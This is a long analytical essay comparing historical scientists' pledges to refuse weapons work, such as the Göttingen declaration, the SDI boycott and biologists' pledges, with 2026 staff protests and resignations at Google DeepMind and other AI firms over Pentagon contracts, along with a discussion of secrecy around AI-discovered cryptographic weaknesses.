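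The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser welcomes caution about disclosing dangerous discoveries but opposes slowing the research (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She argues that people trust a code because experts have tried for years to break it, and that no one can assume a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few labs, so a pause would delay defenders without stopping anyone else. The companies cite her in their statement. She co-founded a firm that sells encryption products, though her argument doesn't depend on that.

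The argument is persuasive if researchers in other countries will make the same discoveries on their own, but weaker if they would get them by theft. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials fear China could steal the labs' work. If they are right, each new result a lab stores is one more thing to steal. Labs can reduce this risk with better security, as both companies say they are doing, but outsiders can't easily check how good that security is.

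### Testing the argument for secrecy

In 1939 only the Columbia physicists were running an experiment similar to the French one, but the French believed that scientists everywhere were working on the neutron question. An agreement among a few people to withhold results can fail because each of them believes that many others are doing the same work. The flu results also came from just two laboratories, but Fouchier had described his at a conference in September 2011, before the board gave its advice, and editors, reviewers and board members had read the manuscripts.

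At least two companies and the officials they briefed have the encryption findings. Withholding the written findings protects less in this case because the labs' models produced them, and someone with an equally capable model and enough computing power could probably repeat the work. Anthropic and OpenAI say they are therefore strengthening the safeguards that stop their commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Szilard had no comparable problem, because the expertise of physicists like Fermi was not sold commercially.

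The longer a result stays dangerous, the slower rediscovery has to be for withholding it to work. The uranium results had to stay secret for the rest of the war, and most would not have. The French and Columbia teams found the neutrons released in fission within weeks of each other. Smyth mentions that a British physicist was suggesting the use of plutonium by December 1940, about seven months after Turner's paper. The flu work used methods familiar to many virologists, so redaction would probably have caused only a modest delay, while keeping the mutations from the people monitoring outbreaks.

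Temporary secrecy suits encryption research better because vulnerable encryption can be replaced. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, so keeping a result secret for a few months has some value. However, two labs separately found weaknesses within the same few months, which suggests that others may soon do the same, and much of the internet will take longer to switch. New encryption also can't protect messages that have already been copied, and the NSA warns that adversaries are now collecting encrypted data to read once they are able to.

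The three gatekeepers differed most in how far researchers could trust them. Breit was a working physicist, his committee was made up mostly of scientists the authors knew, and he offered them credit later. The flu board could only give advice, and it had no way to get the full papers to the right readers. Board member Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist, complained to the NIH that officials had arranged the March meeting to produce the vote they wanted.

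The NSA has the expertise to judge attacks on encryption, but it also breaks codes, so it can gain from a weakness that the public would be safer knowing about. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, writes that much of the cryptography community regards the agency as a malicious actor. He asks whether it knew of these weaknesses earlier and kept them secret. There is no public evidence that it did, and urging everyone to change their encryption quickly would be odd if it wanted to exploit them. As Soghoian understands it, the outside experts who know the details have promised secrecy and would lose access if they talked.

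Outsiders have had to guess at the hidden result. One cryptographic engineer, Filippo Valsorda, inferred from the algorithms flagged in the official advice that it may be a way to attack a widely used family of codes without a quantum computer. Such guessing is hard to prevent, because officials can't tell people which algorithms to replace without hinting to attackers which ones to try. Breit's committee didn't face this problem because it never had to warn the public about graphite.

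Goldwasser wants cryptography researchers to join the coordination between the labs and the security agencies. That would make the arrangement more like Breit's, in which scientists with no stake in a paper read it and decided whether it should be published. The two companies mention consulting only the government in their statement about what to disclose and when.

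## Pledges by physicists and biologists to refuse weapons work

Joseph Rotblat left the atomic bomb project and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. *Rotblat Account* dates his doubts to March of that year, when General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat had joined to stop Hitler from using such a weapon, so he asked to leave once Germany had abandoned its own programme. Intelligence officers then produced a file accusing him of planning to parachute into Poland with the bomb's secrets. The accusation was discredited, but they still insisted that he not reveal his reasons for leaving. He agreed to say that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland.

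Rotblat later asked why others had stayed on the Manhattan Project. The most common reason was curiosity about whether the calculations would prove right. Some colleagues expected the bomb to save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He thought most were content to let other people decide how to use their work. A public pledge might have helped those who feared for their careers, since it is harder to punish fifty people than one, but it would not have persuaded those who stayed out of curiosity.

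Rotblat wrote this account about forty years later, and it may oversimplify what happened. In *The physicist who fought war and cancer*, his biographer Brown (2025) calls the circumstances "far more complicated" but "no less noble". Brown adds that James Chadwick, who led the British team, saw clear advantages in having Rotblat back in Liverpool to revive nuclear research there. *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) reports that Rotblat's papers contradict parts of his account.

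On 12 April 1957, eighteen West German nuclear researchers, including Otto Hahn, Werner Heisenberg and Max Born, publicly refused to take part in "the production, the tests, or the application of atomic weapons" (Bopp, Born and colleagues, 1957, *Göttingen Declaration*). Some of them had written to the defence minister, Franz Josef Strauss, the previous November to oppose nuclear weapons for the new German army. Strauss berated them at a meeting in January and threatened them with the treason law. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer then told reporters that tactical nuclear weapons were merely a development of artillery. The researchers responded in the declaration that a single tactical weapon could do about as much damage as the Hiroshima bomb.

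The signers gave up little by making the declaration, because nobody had asked them to build a bomb and they promised to continue peaceful nuclear research. Five days later Adenauer met five of them, and the government stated that it would not make nuclear weapons and so had no reason to ask for their help. The government also gave up little, since West Germany had already renounced making such weapons in treaties that took effect in 1955. The signers wanted the country to forgo possessing them as well, but in May the government accepted an American plan to equip NATO forces with nuclear delivery systems while American forces kept control of the warheads. German units began training for nuclear war the next spring.

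The public response was larger. According to the University of Göttingen, the declaration heralded a movement against nuclear arms that spread across West Germany the following year. German scientists reaffirmed the declaration in a letter published by their association, VDW (2024), and worried that the war in Ukraine was pushing Germany's renunciation of nuclear weapons out of public awareness. That renunciation has been part of an international treaty since 1990, so no German physicist has had to choose between the pledge and a government contract to build a bomb.

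### What a pledge is meant to achieve

One reason people sign refusal pledges is to avoid personal complicity in weapons work. The Los Alamos Study Group's *Pledge to Renounce Weapons of Mass Destruction* mostly reflects this motive. Its signers promise never to help design, test, maintain or use such weapons, or do research that they have reason to believe others will use for that purpose. Scientists had this motive before such pledges existed. According to Lemarchand (2010), in *Ciencia para la paz y en beneficio de la humanidad*, the British government asked Michael Faraday about using poison gas in the Crimean War, and he answered that it was possible but inhuman and that he would have no part in it.

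Some signers want only to avoid taking part in weapons work, and they succeed even if the weapon goes ahead. Others hope to deprive a project of talent, or to show politicians that experts doubt it. Depriving a project of talent depends on whether people who haven't signed take the jobs. Influencing politicians depends on whether they think the signers know the subject and have given something up.

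Rotblat could not use his departure as a signal, because he had promised to keep quiet about it. The Göttingen declaration was mainly a signal, but it also threatened to withhold the physicists' expertise. Allied law had kept Germans out of applied nuclear physics until the mid-1950s, so West Germany probably had few people who could have replaced the eighteen signatories.

### The boycott of Star Wars

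In March 1983 President Reagan proposed a defence that would make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The research programme that followed, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), was soon nicknamed Star Wars. Its office for basic research began recruiting at universities in the spring of 1985. The office received about 3,000 inquiries and described the academic reaction as immediate and overwhelming. Physicists at the University of Illinois and Cornell University responded with a pledge.

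The American Physical Society (APS) reproduces the main wording of the pledge. The signers called the programme "ill conceived and dangerous" and promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds". They argued that anyone who took part would lend a university's name to a scientifically dubious programme while its officials were looking for prestigious institutions to impress Congress. They encouraged colleagues to join them and hoped to persuade the public and Congress to withdraw support. Eight Berkeley computer scientists gave the same aim in *Statement on Star Wars, UC Berkeley CS Division, 1985* (Thompson, Lawler and colleagues, 1985). Neither text gave depriving the programme of staff as a goal, though many people later judged the boycott by that standard.

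The pledge spread quickly. By October 1985 it had reached more than 40 campuses, and a majority of the physics faculty had signed at 12 of them, according to The Harvard Crimson's *A Commendable Stand* (1985). The Press' *Scientists vow to spurn 'star wars'* (1985) reported that 42 of the 56 faculty and senior researchers in physics at Princeton signed. A Princeton professor of physics and mathematics told the reporter that refusing "probably will hurt them", since the military had most of the new money. Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize* reported that 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed by May 1986. They included majorities in 59 physics departments and 57% of the faculty at the country's top 20 physics departments. More than 500 British scientists, 22 of them Fellows of the Royal Society, made a similar promise, according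 to The Scientist's *U.K. Petition Rejects SDI*.

Petitions attract people who already agree, so the Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposed SDI, hired a polling firm to telephone 549 physicists chosen at random from the American Physical Society's directory. Of the physicists polled, 54% thought SDI was a step in the wrong direction and 29% disagreed. They opposed deploying it by 62% to 23%, and those who said they knew most about it opposed it most strongly. They also opposed testing it by 49% to 43%, but that gap is too small to be sure of in a sample of that size. Basic laboratory research was the only part of the programme that most of them supported, by 77% to 21%, and the pledge asked them to refuse it.

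The poll is also a better measure of opinion than the lists of names. In its random sample, opponents of SDI outnumbered supporters by a little under two to one. The lists suggest a ratio of about forty to one, with 3,700 faculty signatures against SDI and around 90 scientists on a committee in favour, the Science and Engineering Committee for a Secure World. The committee's acting chairman was Frederick Seitz of Rockefeller University, and its members included the physicist John Wheeler and Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos. A postal survey of the National Academy of Sciences found 461 members against SDI and 20 in favour, but only 36% replied, and the covering letter began by calling the programme doomed to failure.

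### How many people have to refuse

Suppose a project has J places and A qualified people willing to apply. It runs short only if the share who refuse exceeds 1 − J/A. With two applicants for each place, more than half must refuse before a place stays empty, and with ten, more than nine in ten must.

Colonel Leon DeLorme, an SDI spokesman, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists' 'Star Wars' Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program* (1986) that the division that worked with universities had received about 3,000 unsolicited proposals in the first months of 1986 and could fund only about 10% of them. The figure for inquiries in 1985 was also 3,000, so he may have been describing the same submissions. With about 300 grants available, 90% of the applicants would have had to withdraw before any grant went unclaimed.

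The true threshold was probably higher. The boycott had been running for a year by then, so the 3,000 proposals should have come only from people who had not signed. If 57% of all likely applicants had signed, as in the elite departments, the 3,000 would be the remaining 43% of a pool of about 7,000. Roughly 96% of those 7,000 would then have had to refuse.

This assumes every proposal was worth funding, which is unlikely. The table keeps the 300 grants fixed and varies how many of the 3,000 proposals were usable.

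| Usable proposals | Usable proposals per grant | Share of their authors who must refuse before a grant goes unfilled |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 10 | More than 90% |
| 1,500 | 5 | More than 80% |
| 600 | 2 | More than 50% |
| 300 | 1 | Any |

In the third row, a boycott by 57% of the authors would have worked. The outcome depends on how many people have the scarcest skill a project needs, which is why eighteen Germans may have had more leverage than 6,500 Americans. The number of proposals may overstate participation, because DeLorme had an interest in making the programme look popular and one professor can send several. But this would change the answer only if there were very few usable proposals.

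The 57% figure also covered only 20 departments. The American Physical Society had 37,000 members, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986), so even if every signer had belonged to it, they would have made up less than 18% of the membership. James Ionson, SDI's chief scientist for university research, said that the vast majority of signers worked in fields "not germane" to the programme. He was hardly neutral, but the fields of the best-known signers give his claim some support. Subrahmanyan Chandrasekhar studied stars and Steven Weinberg was a particle theorist, so neither was an obvious choice to design laser weapons. According to the Harvard Crimson, however, many prominent signers could have used the money for problems in their own fields.

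Universities were also a small part of the programme. According to Physics Today's *SDI* (1987), SDI started in 1984 with about $1 billion of missile-defence work already under way at national laboratories and military contractors. The pledge did not reach most of the people doing that work. Simon Worden, an assistant to the programme's director, noted that very little SDI research was basic. The boycott's supporters did not expect to shut the programme down. Lisbeth Gronlund, a Cornell graduate student who helped organise it, conceded that "there are lots of people still willing to work on it".

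Only a wider refusal could have reached the laboratories and contractors, and physicists showed little interest in one. At a meeting in April 1986, Charles Schwartz of Berkeley proposed a worldwide strike in which physicists would gradually withdraw from everything that contributed to the arms race. The audience received the idea with "more-or-less friendly tolerance", according to Physics Today's *APS groups discuss SDI impact on physics*, and one of the session's organisers thought it ridiculous to stop teaching physics because people abuse it. Students were more interested in Schwartz's other proposal, to collect data on jobs outside the military. Graduates were complaining that they couldn't find such jobs, and the Pentagon's share of physics funding was rising as the petitions grew.

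### What Congress did

SDI officials had treated participation in the research as support for the programme. Vera Kistiakowsky of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), writing in the newsletter of the Forum on Physics and Society (1986), expected them to present each university grant to Congress as support too. The presidents of MIT and Caltech had both publicly objected that taking SDI money was not an institutional endorsement. A refusal was therefore informative even if somebody else took the grant, because it stopped officials from counting silence as approval.

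Congress gave SDI much less than the administration asked for. In Physics Today's figures, which combine Defense and Energy Department funding, the gap widened as the boycott spread.

| Fiscal year | Requested | Appropriated | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | $2.0 billion | $1.6 billion | 19% |
| 1986 | $4.0 billion | $3.1 billion | 22% |
| 1987 | $5.4 billion | $3.5 billion | 35% |

Congress made the 1985 cut before the pledge existed, so the boycott can explain at most the later increase in the cuts. Other factors could also explain that increase. The federal deficit was large, a new law required Congress to reduce it, and the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 made a defence built on space launches look less plausible. The 1987 cut was serious enough that the programme's director had warned in advance of a "major, major impact", but the budget still more than doubled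 in two years.

John Kogut, an Illinois physicist who helped to organise the boycott, claimed that the campaign had convinced many members of Congress (Kogut, in *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program*). Scribner, in *The SDI 'Quick Fix' Is Fading Fast*, links Congress's loss of confidence in the programme to technical studies by respected experts. Scribner's explanation better fits what 49 senators, including nine Republicans, wrote in May 1986. They complained that the budget had outpaced progress in the technology and that the programme was rushing towards a premature decision. Neither complaint depends on how many professors had refused money. The boycott may still have helped by making the experts' doubts newsworthy, but nobody can separate its effect from that of the other causes.

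### The laboratory scientists' letter

Scientists in industrial and government laboratories opposed SDI without pledging to refuse work on it. They had little say over who paid for their projects, so for some, a pledge would have meant promising to resign. In March 1986 fourteen scientists, including the physicist Philip Anderson and the computer scientist John Backus, began circulating an open letter to Congress. Anderson, Backus and colleagues (1986) wrote that administration statements had given a false impression of almost unanimous support. They said that a defence able to make nuclear weapons obsolete was not feasible in the foreseeable future, and that a partial one would escalate the arms race. They asked Congress to limit the programme to exploratory research.

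More than 1,600 people had signed the letter by June, many of whom were working on SDI, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *'Star wars' under the gun*. The scientists presented it at a news conference sponsored by the two senators who led the coalition for a smaller budget. The Scientist later reported 2,100 signers from 81 laboratories.

This letter was probably a better signal than the boycott, though its signers gave up less. Ionson could not easily dismiss them as people from irrelevant fields. One sponsor, J. Carson Mark, had directed the theoretical work on new weapons at Los Alamos for 26 years, and he told reporters that countering an SDI system would be much simpler than building a faultless one. The request was also close to the view physicists had expressed in the poll, that research should continue without deployment. The senators could act on it at once because a budget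 vote could deliver what it asked for. Employees of AI companies who petition against their employers' military contracts are in a similar position to the signers, since many of them can't choose their projects either.

The letter did not take any labour away from SDI. Its signers could keep building a system they had told Congress would not work, which would not have satisfied a colleague who wanted to avoid complicity. If they had resigned, they would have been in Rotblat's position, except that they would have been free to explain why.

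### The biologists' pledge

In the late 1980s, biologists and chemists circulated their own pledge with help from the Council for Responsible Genetics, an American non-profit. Signers promised not to knowingly do research or teaching that would help anyone develop chemical or biological weapons. The Reagan administration had quadrupled spending on the Army's biological defence research, and the organisers worried that other countries might suspect the research was a cover for developing weapons.

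The pledge had about 500 signers in July 1988. The Los Angeles Times editorial *The High Cost of Whiz Kids* praised the signers but noted that the Pentagon, whose budget for chemical and biological work had grown 500% during the decade, did not seem worried about finding other researchers. By October 1989 the organisers counted more than 800 American signers, a tiny fraction of the country's biologists and chemists. The organisers planned to present the names at the 1991 review of the Biological Weapons Convention and call for ways to verify compliance.

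The United States had officially ended its biological weapons programme in 1969, so by 1988 there was no official programme for a pledge to deprive of scientists. The remaining dispute was over defensive research, and the pledge's wording left much to the signer's judgment. A microbiologist developing an anthrax vaccine for the Army could sign in good conscience if she thought the work was purely defensive. The number of signatures therefore can't show whether anyone turned down a grant. The pledge was better suited to supporting the treaty, since it let diplomats see that some scientists wanted stricter enforcement of a ban their governments had already accepted.

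### Colleagues who press each other to refuse

Jack Ruina, an electrical engineer at MIT, was deeply concerned about SDI's goals but opposed the boycott. In *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, he pointed out that researchers depend on one another's judgment, above all in peer review. This works because colleagues judge the merit of the research. If they also judge which causes are just, and press each other to choose projects accordingly, they influence research for reasons unrelated to its quality. He thought this harmful even when the pressure was informal and the university took no position.

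The organisers replied mainly that SDI would make nuclear war more likely while offering only imaginary protection from it, which Kogut described as their overriding reason. Kistiakowsky came closer to answering Ruina by arguing that the money itself restricted academic freedom. SDI officials chose projects for their usefulness to the programme as well as their scientific merit. They had not ruled out classifying university work, and they were expanding a narrow field while other basic research shrank by about 8% in a year. A graduate student whose only available funding came from SDI could not choose a thesis topic freely either.

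Ruina's objection applies to any norm of refusal, because such a norm works through pressure from colleagues. The objection is strongest where the profession is divided, as physicists were over SDI research, and much weaker where almost everyone agrees, as biologists do that they should not make anthrax bombs. The pledge asked signers only to encourage others. The Pentagon could apply financial pressure. At his confirmation hearing in July 1985, Donald Hicks, the incoming undersecretary of defense, told senators that he was "not particularly interested" in funding outspoken opponents of the department's aims, even for basic research.

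## Refusal by staff inside AI companies

A professor who signed the Star Wars pledge gave up a possible grant but kept her job. An engineer at an AI company can't refuse military funding in the same way, because the company signs the contract and may not tell her about it. She often can't avoid contributing to military uses either, because her general improvements to a model also reach its military users. She can argue with her managers, criticise them in public or resign.

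The longest-running case is at Google, where leaders made several promises about military work between 2014 and 2018. Staff have been trying to hold them to those promises since.

### The promises of 2014 and 2018

Google bought the London AI company DeepMind in 2014. According to Turner's *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, its co-founder Demis Hassabis has said that the acquisition agreement ruled out military or intelligence uses for any "technology coming out of DeepMind". The public evidence for this promise is Hassabis's word. Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind researcher until October 2026, says that an independent ethics board, reportedly another condition of the sale, held one informal meeting in 2015 and then lapsed.

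In March 2018 Gizmodo reported that Google was helping with Project Maven, the Pentagon's drone-video programme. Staff wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that "Google should not be in the business of war", and asked him to cancel the project and announce that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. In April the New York Times' *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* reported that the letter had more than 3,100 signatures and that the software could improve the targeting of drone strikes. The total later passed 4,000, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software* (2018). Academics supported the staff in ICRAC's *Open Letter in Support of Google Employees and Tech Workers*.

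Fortune (2018), citing Gizmodo, reported in May that about a dozen employees had resigned. Kelleher (2018) wrote of "dozens" in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, but the lower figure comes from Gizmodo, which broke the story. Google decided not to renew the contract, and on 7 June Pichai published a set of AI principles. They ruled out technology likely to cause overall harm, weapons, surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms", and anything whose purpose violated international law and human rights.

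The staff had wanted Google to build no warfare technology at all, but Pichai said it might still work with the military on cybersecurity, training and veterans' healthcare. The weapons clause covered only technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or directly facilitate injury, and Kelleher pointed out that nobody could tell which weapons that meant. Software that labels vehicles in drone footage arguably has another principal purpose, so the clause might have permitted Maven. Even so, the clause had some effect at first. Later that year Google withdrew from the competition for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, saying it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles, though it also lacked some of the required certifications.

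In the same year the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technology, organised a pledge on lethal autonomous weapons. Its signers called for laws against these weapons and promised that, until such laws existed, they would "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of them. DeepMind signed as an organisation, and Hassabis and Jeff Dean, who later became Google's chief scientist, signed as individuals.

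Google's management could rewrite the AI principles whenever it liked, whereas the pledge bound Hassabis and Dean personally, whatever Google decided.

### How Google dropped the weapons clause

On 16 May 2024 about 200 DeepMind employees, roughly 5% of its staff, sent a letter urging the company to drop its military contracts. They named no army but linked to a report on Google's work for the Israeli military. The public learned of the letter only in August, through *Time* magazine, according to Nover's *Deep conflict at DeepMind*. The letter changed nothing, which Nover had thought likely at a company with billions of dollars' worth of military contracts.

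On 4 February 2025 Google published new principles without the earlier prohibitions on weapons and surveillance. Hassabis co-wrote the announcement and then told an interviewer that "nothing's changed about our principles". Turner argues that the two statements can't both be true, and he is plainly right about the text. Hassabis may have meant that Google still weighed harms against benefits in each case. But under a promise to weigh harms and benefits, an employee can't point to a weapons contract and say that her managers have broken the rules, as she could when weapons were prohibited.

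Hassabis denied any change instead of calling the old promise a mistake, and so treated it as something he ought to keep. Other companies' leaders, and later Google's own management, challenged the norm itself by openly defending military work.

### The campaign of 2026

In late February 2026 the Pentagon gave Anthropic until the end of the week to accept an "any lawful use" clause. Alex Turner, a research scientist on DeepMind's safety team, had already been lobbying Google to stop selling cloud services to immigration agencies. He then tried to keep the company from accepting the same clause.

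Turner began with a message in DeepMind's internal discussion channel, which drew more than 125 heart reactions. He understood that Google discouraged organising through large channels, so he privately asked the people who had reacted to sign a petition to Dean. By his count, about 250 people signed within a day or two. He chose Dean because he thought Google could easily replace a hundred ordinary engineers but not a co-leader of its Gemini models. He also preferred to rely on one person. He reasoned that if ten senior people threatened to leave together, Google could offer a few of them a large retention bonus and the others would lose confidence.

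In March Anthropic went to court over its designation as a supply-chain risk. AI professionals at rival companies filed a brief arguing that Anthropic's technical and policy concerns were legitimate. Dean signed it, although Google had stayed publicly silent. Other DeepMind researchers also signed, including eight whom Turner says he recruited.

People familiar with the talks told *The New York Times* in March that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped a contract in 2018 after staff protests. A former official said that the signatures on the brief had increased these worries, and that some in the administration feared Google would pull out again. This is the best evidence that the Maven protest, which involved a petition and about a dozen resignations, was still making officials doubt Google as a supplier eight years later.

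The doubts didn't last long enough to prevent a deal, and they may have made its terms worse. A buyer who fears that a supplier will withdraw has good reason to demand a contract that gives the supplier no veto, and in Turner's reading, the Pentagon got such a contract.

Senior managers kept telling Turner that Google's leaders shared his concerns and would never sign. He wrote a memo explaining why he expected them to sign, but doesn't think it persuaded anyone. He also sent Hassabis proposed contract terms, which senior policy staff never answered. Reassurance like the managers' is easy to give, and it discourages staff from acting while they still have time.

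In April several hundred employees signed a letter asking Pichai to refuse all classified military work. Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) published parts of it on 27 April, when the signers still believed negotiations were going on. More than 20 directors and vice presidents signed openly, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. The signers argued that rejecting every classified workload was the only way to guarantee that Google wouldn't be associated with inhumane or extremely harmful uses. Turner signed too, although he thought a ban on all classified contracts was the wrong line to draw.

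News that Google had signed the deal came out the same day, and Turner learned of it from a group chat at 11:45 that night. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that management told staff in a memo that Google "proudly" works with the US military and would continue to. Counts of the letter's signers at that point range from 580 to just over 600. About a week later, a DeepMind researcher put the total at around a thousand and said many employees still hadn't heard of the deal.

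### The pledge and Jeff Dean

Turner's account is the fullest from inside the company, and he wrote it partly to reproach people he thought had done too little. Independent reporting confirms the petition, the brief and the letter. His belief that Dean could have stopped the deal is a guess. He reasons that if Dean had threatened to leave, the contract would contain at least one binding limit. But the Pentagon was demanding the same clause from other suppliers, and Turner concedes that it would have refused the terms he proposed. A threat from Dean might have led Google to abandon the deal, or it might have failed in private. Turner had lunch with Dean in March and won't say what they discussed. Neither Dean nor Hassabis appears to have answered him publicly.

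Turner has a stronger case about the 2018 pledge. He thinks a signer whose company has sold its models without binding limits has three honest options: explain how staying fits the pledge, renounce the pledge, or quit. Someone defending a signer who stays could answer that the deal merely fails to prohibit autonomous weapons. The DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan opposes the deal but thinks models like Gemini are still too large and slow to run on a drone. Google reportedly stopped bidding for a drone contract, which Turner accepts as a sign that its ethics review sometimes works.

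The signers may not have broken the literal terms of their promise. But they promised not to "support" the use of autonomous weapons, and a company that can't see what its customer does with a model can't know whether it is supporting that use. The signers who stayed seem to owe at least an explanation.

Dean left Google on 5 August. Turner welcomed his departure as consistent with the pledge but noted that no public information connected it to the deal. On the same day, Hassabis moved from chief executive of DeepMind to chairman. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, describes a lab that had missed release dates, lost prominent researchers to rivals, and was losing independence to Google's Californian headquarters (Google disputes the last point). Dean may have left for any of these reasons, or for others. If he did leave over the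 deal, he avoided the work without letting the Pentagon or his colleagues know why, as Rotblat did in 1944.

### The people who resigned

Turner left on 9 June without another job, and says he turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team. According to the blog Hive Security, *Business Insider* reported two days later that René Mayrhofer, a director responsible for Android platform security, had resigned. Mayrhofer wrote to colleagues that management had lost its moral compass, and called his decision "unavoidable" (Collins, 2026, *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*).

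Two more DeepMind researchers went public in October. Kirsch, who had written in the spring that he was "incredibly ashamed" of the lab, resigned because he thought Google's oversight was too weak for military and classified settings. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, had joined in 2023 to work on routing electricity through power grids more efficiently. Biddle (2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*) reports that she stopped work the day after Google announced the deal and used up her sick leave and holiday before resigning in October. In her farewell letter, she urged colleagues to "stay human".

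Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) quotes a BBC report in which Liguori said her contract "in principle" forbids her to criticise Google for the rest of her life. Other employees told the BBC that the same restriction makes them afraid to talk. Google replied that it has channels for raising concerns and strict policies against retaliation. Those channels lead to the managers who signed the military contract, so they are of little use to an employee who thinks the public should know about it.

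The people who resigned disagreed about what Google should have done. Liguori opposes helping any military kill, and has also come to think that general-purpose AI will do more harm than good. Turner would have sold models to the Pentagon under binding limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Kirsch objects mainly to Google's lack of control over what the customer does. The staff letters also differed. The April letter asked Google to refuse classified work, and the 2018 letter asked it not to build warfare technology of any kind.

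### Why staff had more power in 2018

Google risked little by giving up Maven in 2018. The contract was reportedly worth about $9 million at first, and the government didn't threaten to punish the company for leaving. In 2026, Google would have risked the treatment Anthropic had received if it refused. Its managers could also argue that refusing would not keep AI out of classified systems, because OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms.

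The staff had also become easier to ignore. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs had weakened employees and that companies hoped AI might replace some engineers. She said Google had learned from Maven to restrict internal discussion, and had closed many mailing lists and its internal social network. Without these channels, staff had trouble finding each other to organise a petition, which is why Turner resorted to counting hearts.

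The 2026 protest was also smaller. In 2018, 4,000 people signed the letter against Maven, nearly one in twenty of the roughly 85,000 employees at Alphabet, Google's parent company. By 2025 Alphabet had more than twice as many employees, and the 2026 letter had about a thousand signatures, or roughly one in two hundred. Some of the difference may be due to secrecy, since employees who hadn't heard of the letter couldn't sign it.

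Resignations also hurt a company less when it is already losing people for other reasons. In one week in June, Google lost Noam Shazeer, a co-leader of Gemini, to OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. Employees blamed aggressive poaching, frustration at falling behind, and the prospect of shares in companies about to go public. Google responded with large bonuses for some who stayed. Its managers could therefore treat the loss of a few safety researchers and engineers as ordinary turnover. One current DeepMind employee told the BBC that people at the start of their careers could fill the vacancies.

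### OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal on the day Anthropic's deadline expired, after saying it supported Anthropic's red lines. Employees objected, and customers boycotted ChatGPT. Caitlin Kalinowski, who ran robotics and hardware, resigned. She argued that the company had rushed the agreement and that safeguards against domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons deserved more deliberation, according to *OpenAI Hardware Chief Resigns Over Pentagon Deal Safeguards* (2026).

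Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) describes how OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then moved to amend a deal that he admitted looked "opportunistic and sloppy". Google's staff got no such concession. But OpenAI's staff had help from paying customers, and outsiders cannot tell which group Altman was responding to. The DeepMind researcher who spoke to Fortune suspected that the anger at OpenAI also protected Google, because people had got used to such deals by April.

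In February 2019, soon after the Maven dispute, a group of Microsoft employees demanded that the company cancel a $479 million contract to supply the US Army with augmented-reality headsets. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, replied that Microsoft would not withhold technology from elected institutions in democracies, and he kept the contract. In 2025 other employees protested against the company's cloud services for the Israeli military, and Microsoft dismissed several of them after they disrupted events and occupied offices. That September Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military unit after *The Guardian* reported that the unit was storing huge numbers of Palestinian phone calls on the company's servers, and it credited the newspaper's reporting. The protesters had kept attention on the issue for more than a year, but published evidence of a specific abuse seems to have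 mattered more than the number of protesters.

In 2026 Microsoft filed its own brief in support of Anthropic and also accepted "any lawful purpose" terms for classified work. Defending a competitor's right to refuse required less of Microsoft than refusing would have.

### What each form of refusal cost and achieved

| Form | Cost to the employee | Cost to the firm | Observed result |
|---|---|---|---|
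| Petition or open letter | Low when hundreds sign, higher for managers who sign by name | Bad publicity and a hint that people may leave | Google left Maven in 2018, when about a dozen people also resigned; no change after the letters of 2024 and 2026 |
| Personal pledge | Nothing until the employer changes course, then possibly the job | Loss of any signer who keeps the promise by leaving | Google signed the 2026 deal while its best-known signers were still there; Dean left later without giving the deal as a reason |
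| Public dissent, including the legal brief | Risk of retaliation and of breaching a contract | The customer doubts that the firm is reliable | Pentagon officials hesitated over Google for some weeks, then signed |
| Resignation | Salary, unvested shares and influence inside the firm | The price of a replacement, which is high only for rare skills | Added to the pressure over Maven; no known change to Google's 2026 contract after at least four |

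The employees who sacrificed the most did not achieve the most. Mayrhofer and Turner gave up far more than the people who signed the Maven letter, but they resigned after the contract was in place, when Google had little to gain by listening. Signing the legal brief was a smaller sacrifice than resigning, but the brief came while the Pentagon was still choosing its suppliers, and it probably affected the talks more than all four resignations together.

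The Maven protesters also acted late, but their contract was coming up for renewal, and Google could satisfy them by letting it expire. Staff have difficulty controlling the timing of their protests when the company negotiates in secret. Google's employees learned of the 2026 negotiations mainly from the press.

The table omits any military work that Google's managers may have turned down because they expected trouble from staff, since the public would not hear about contracts they never pursued. Google also kept a written rule against weapons for about six years after Maven, and it probably would not have adopted that rule without the protest.

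### What researchers said they would do

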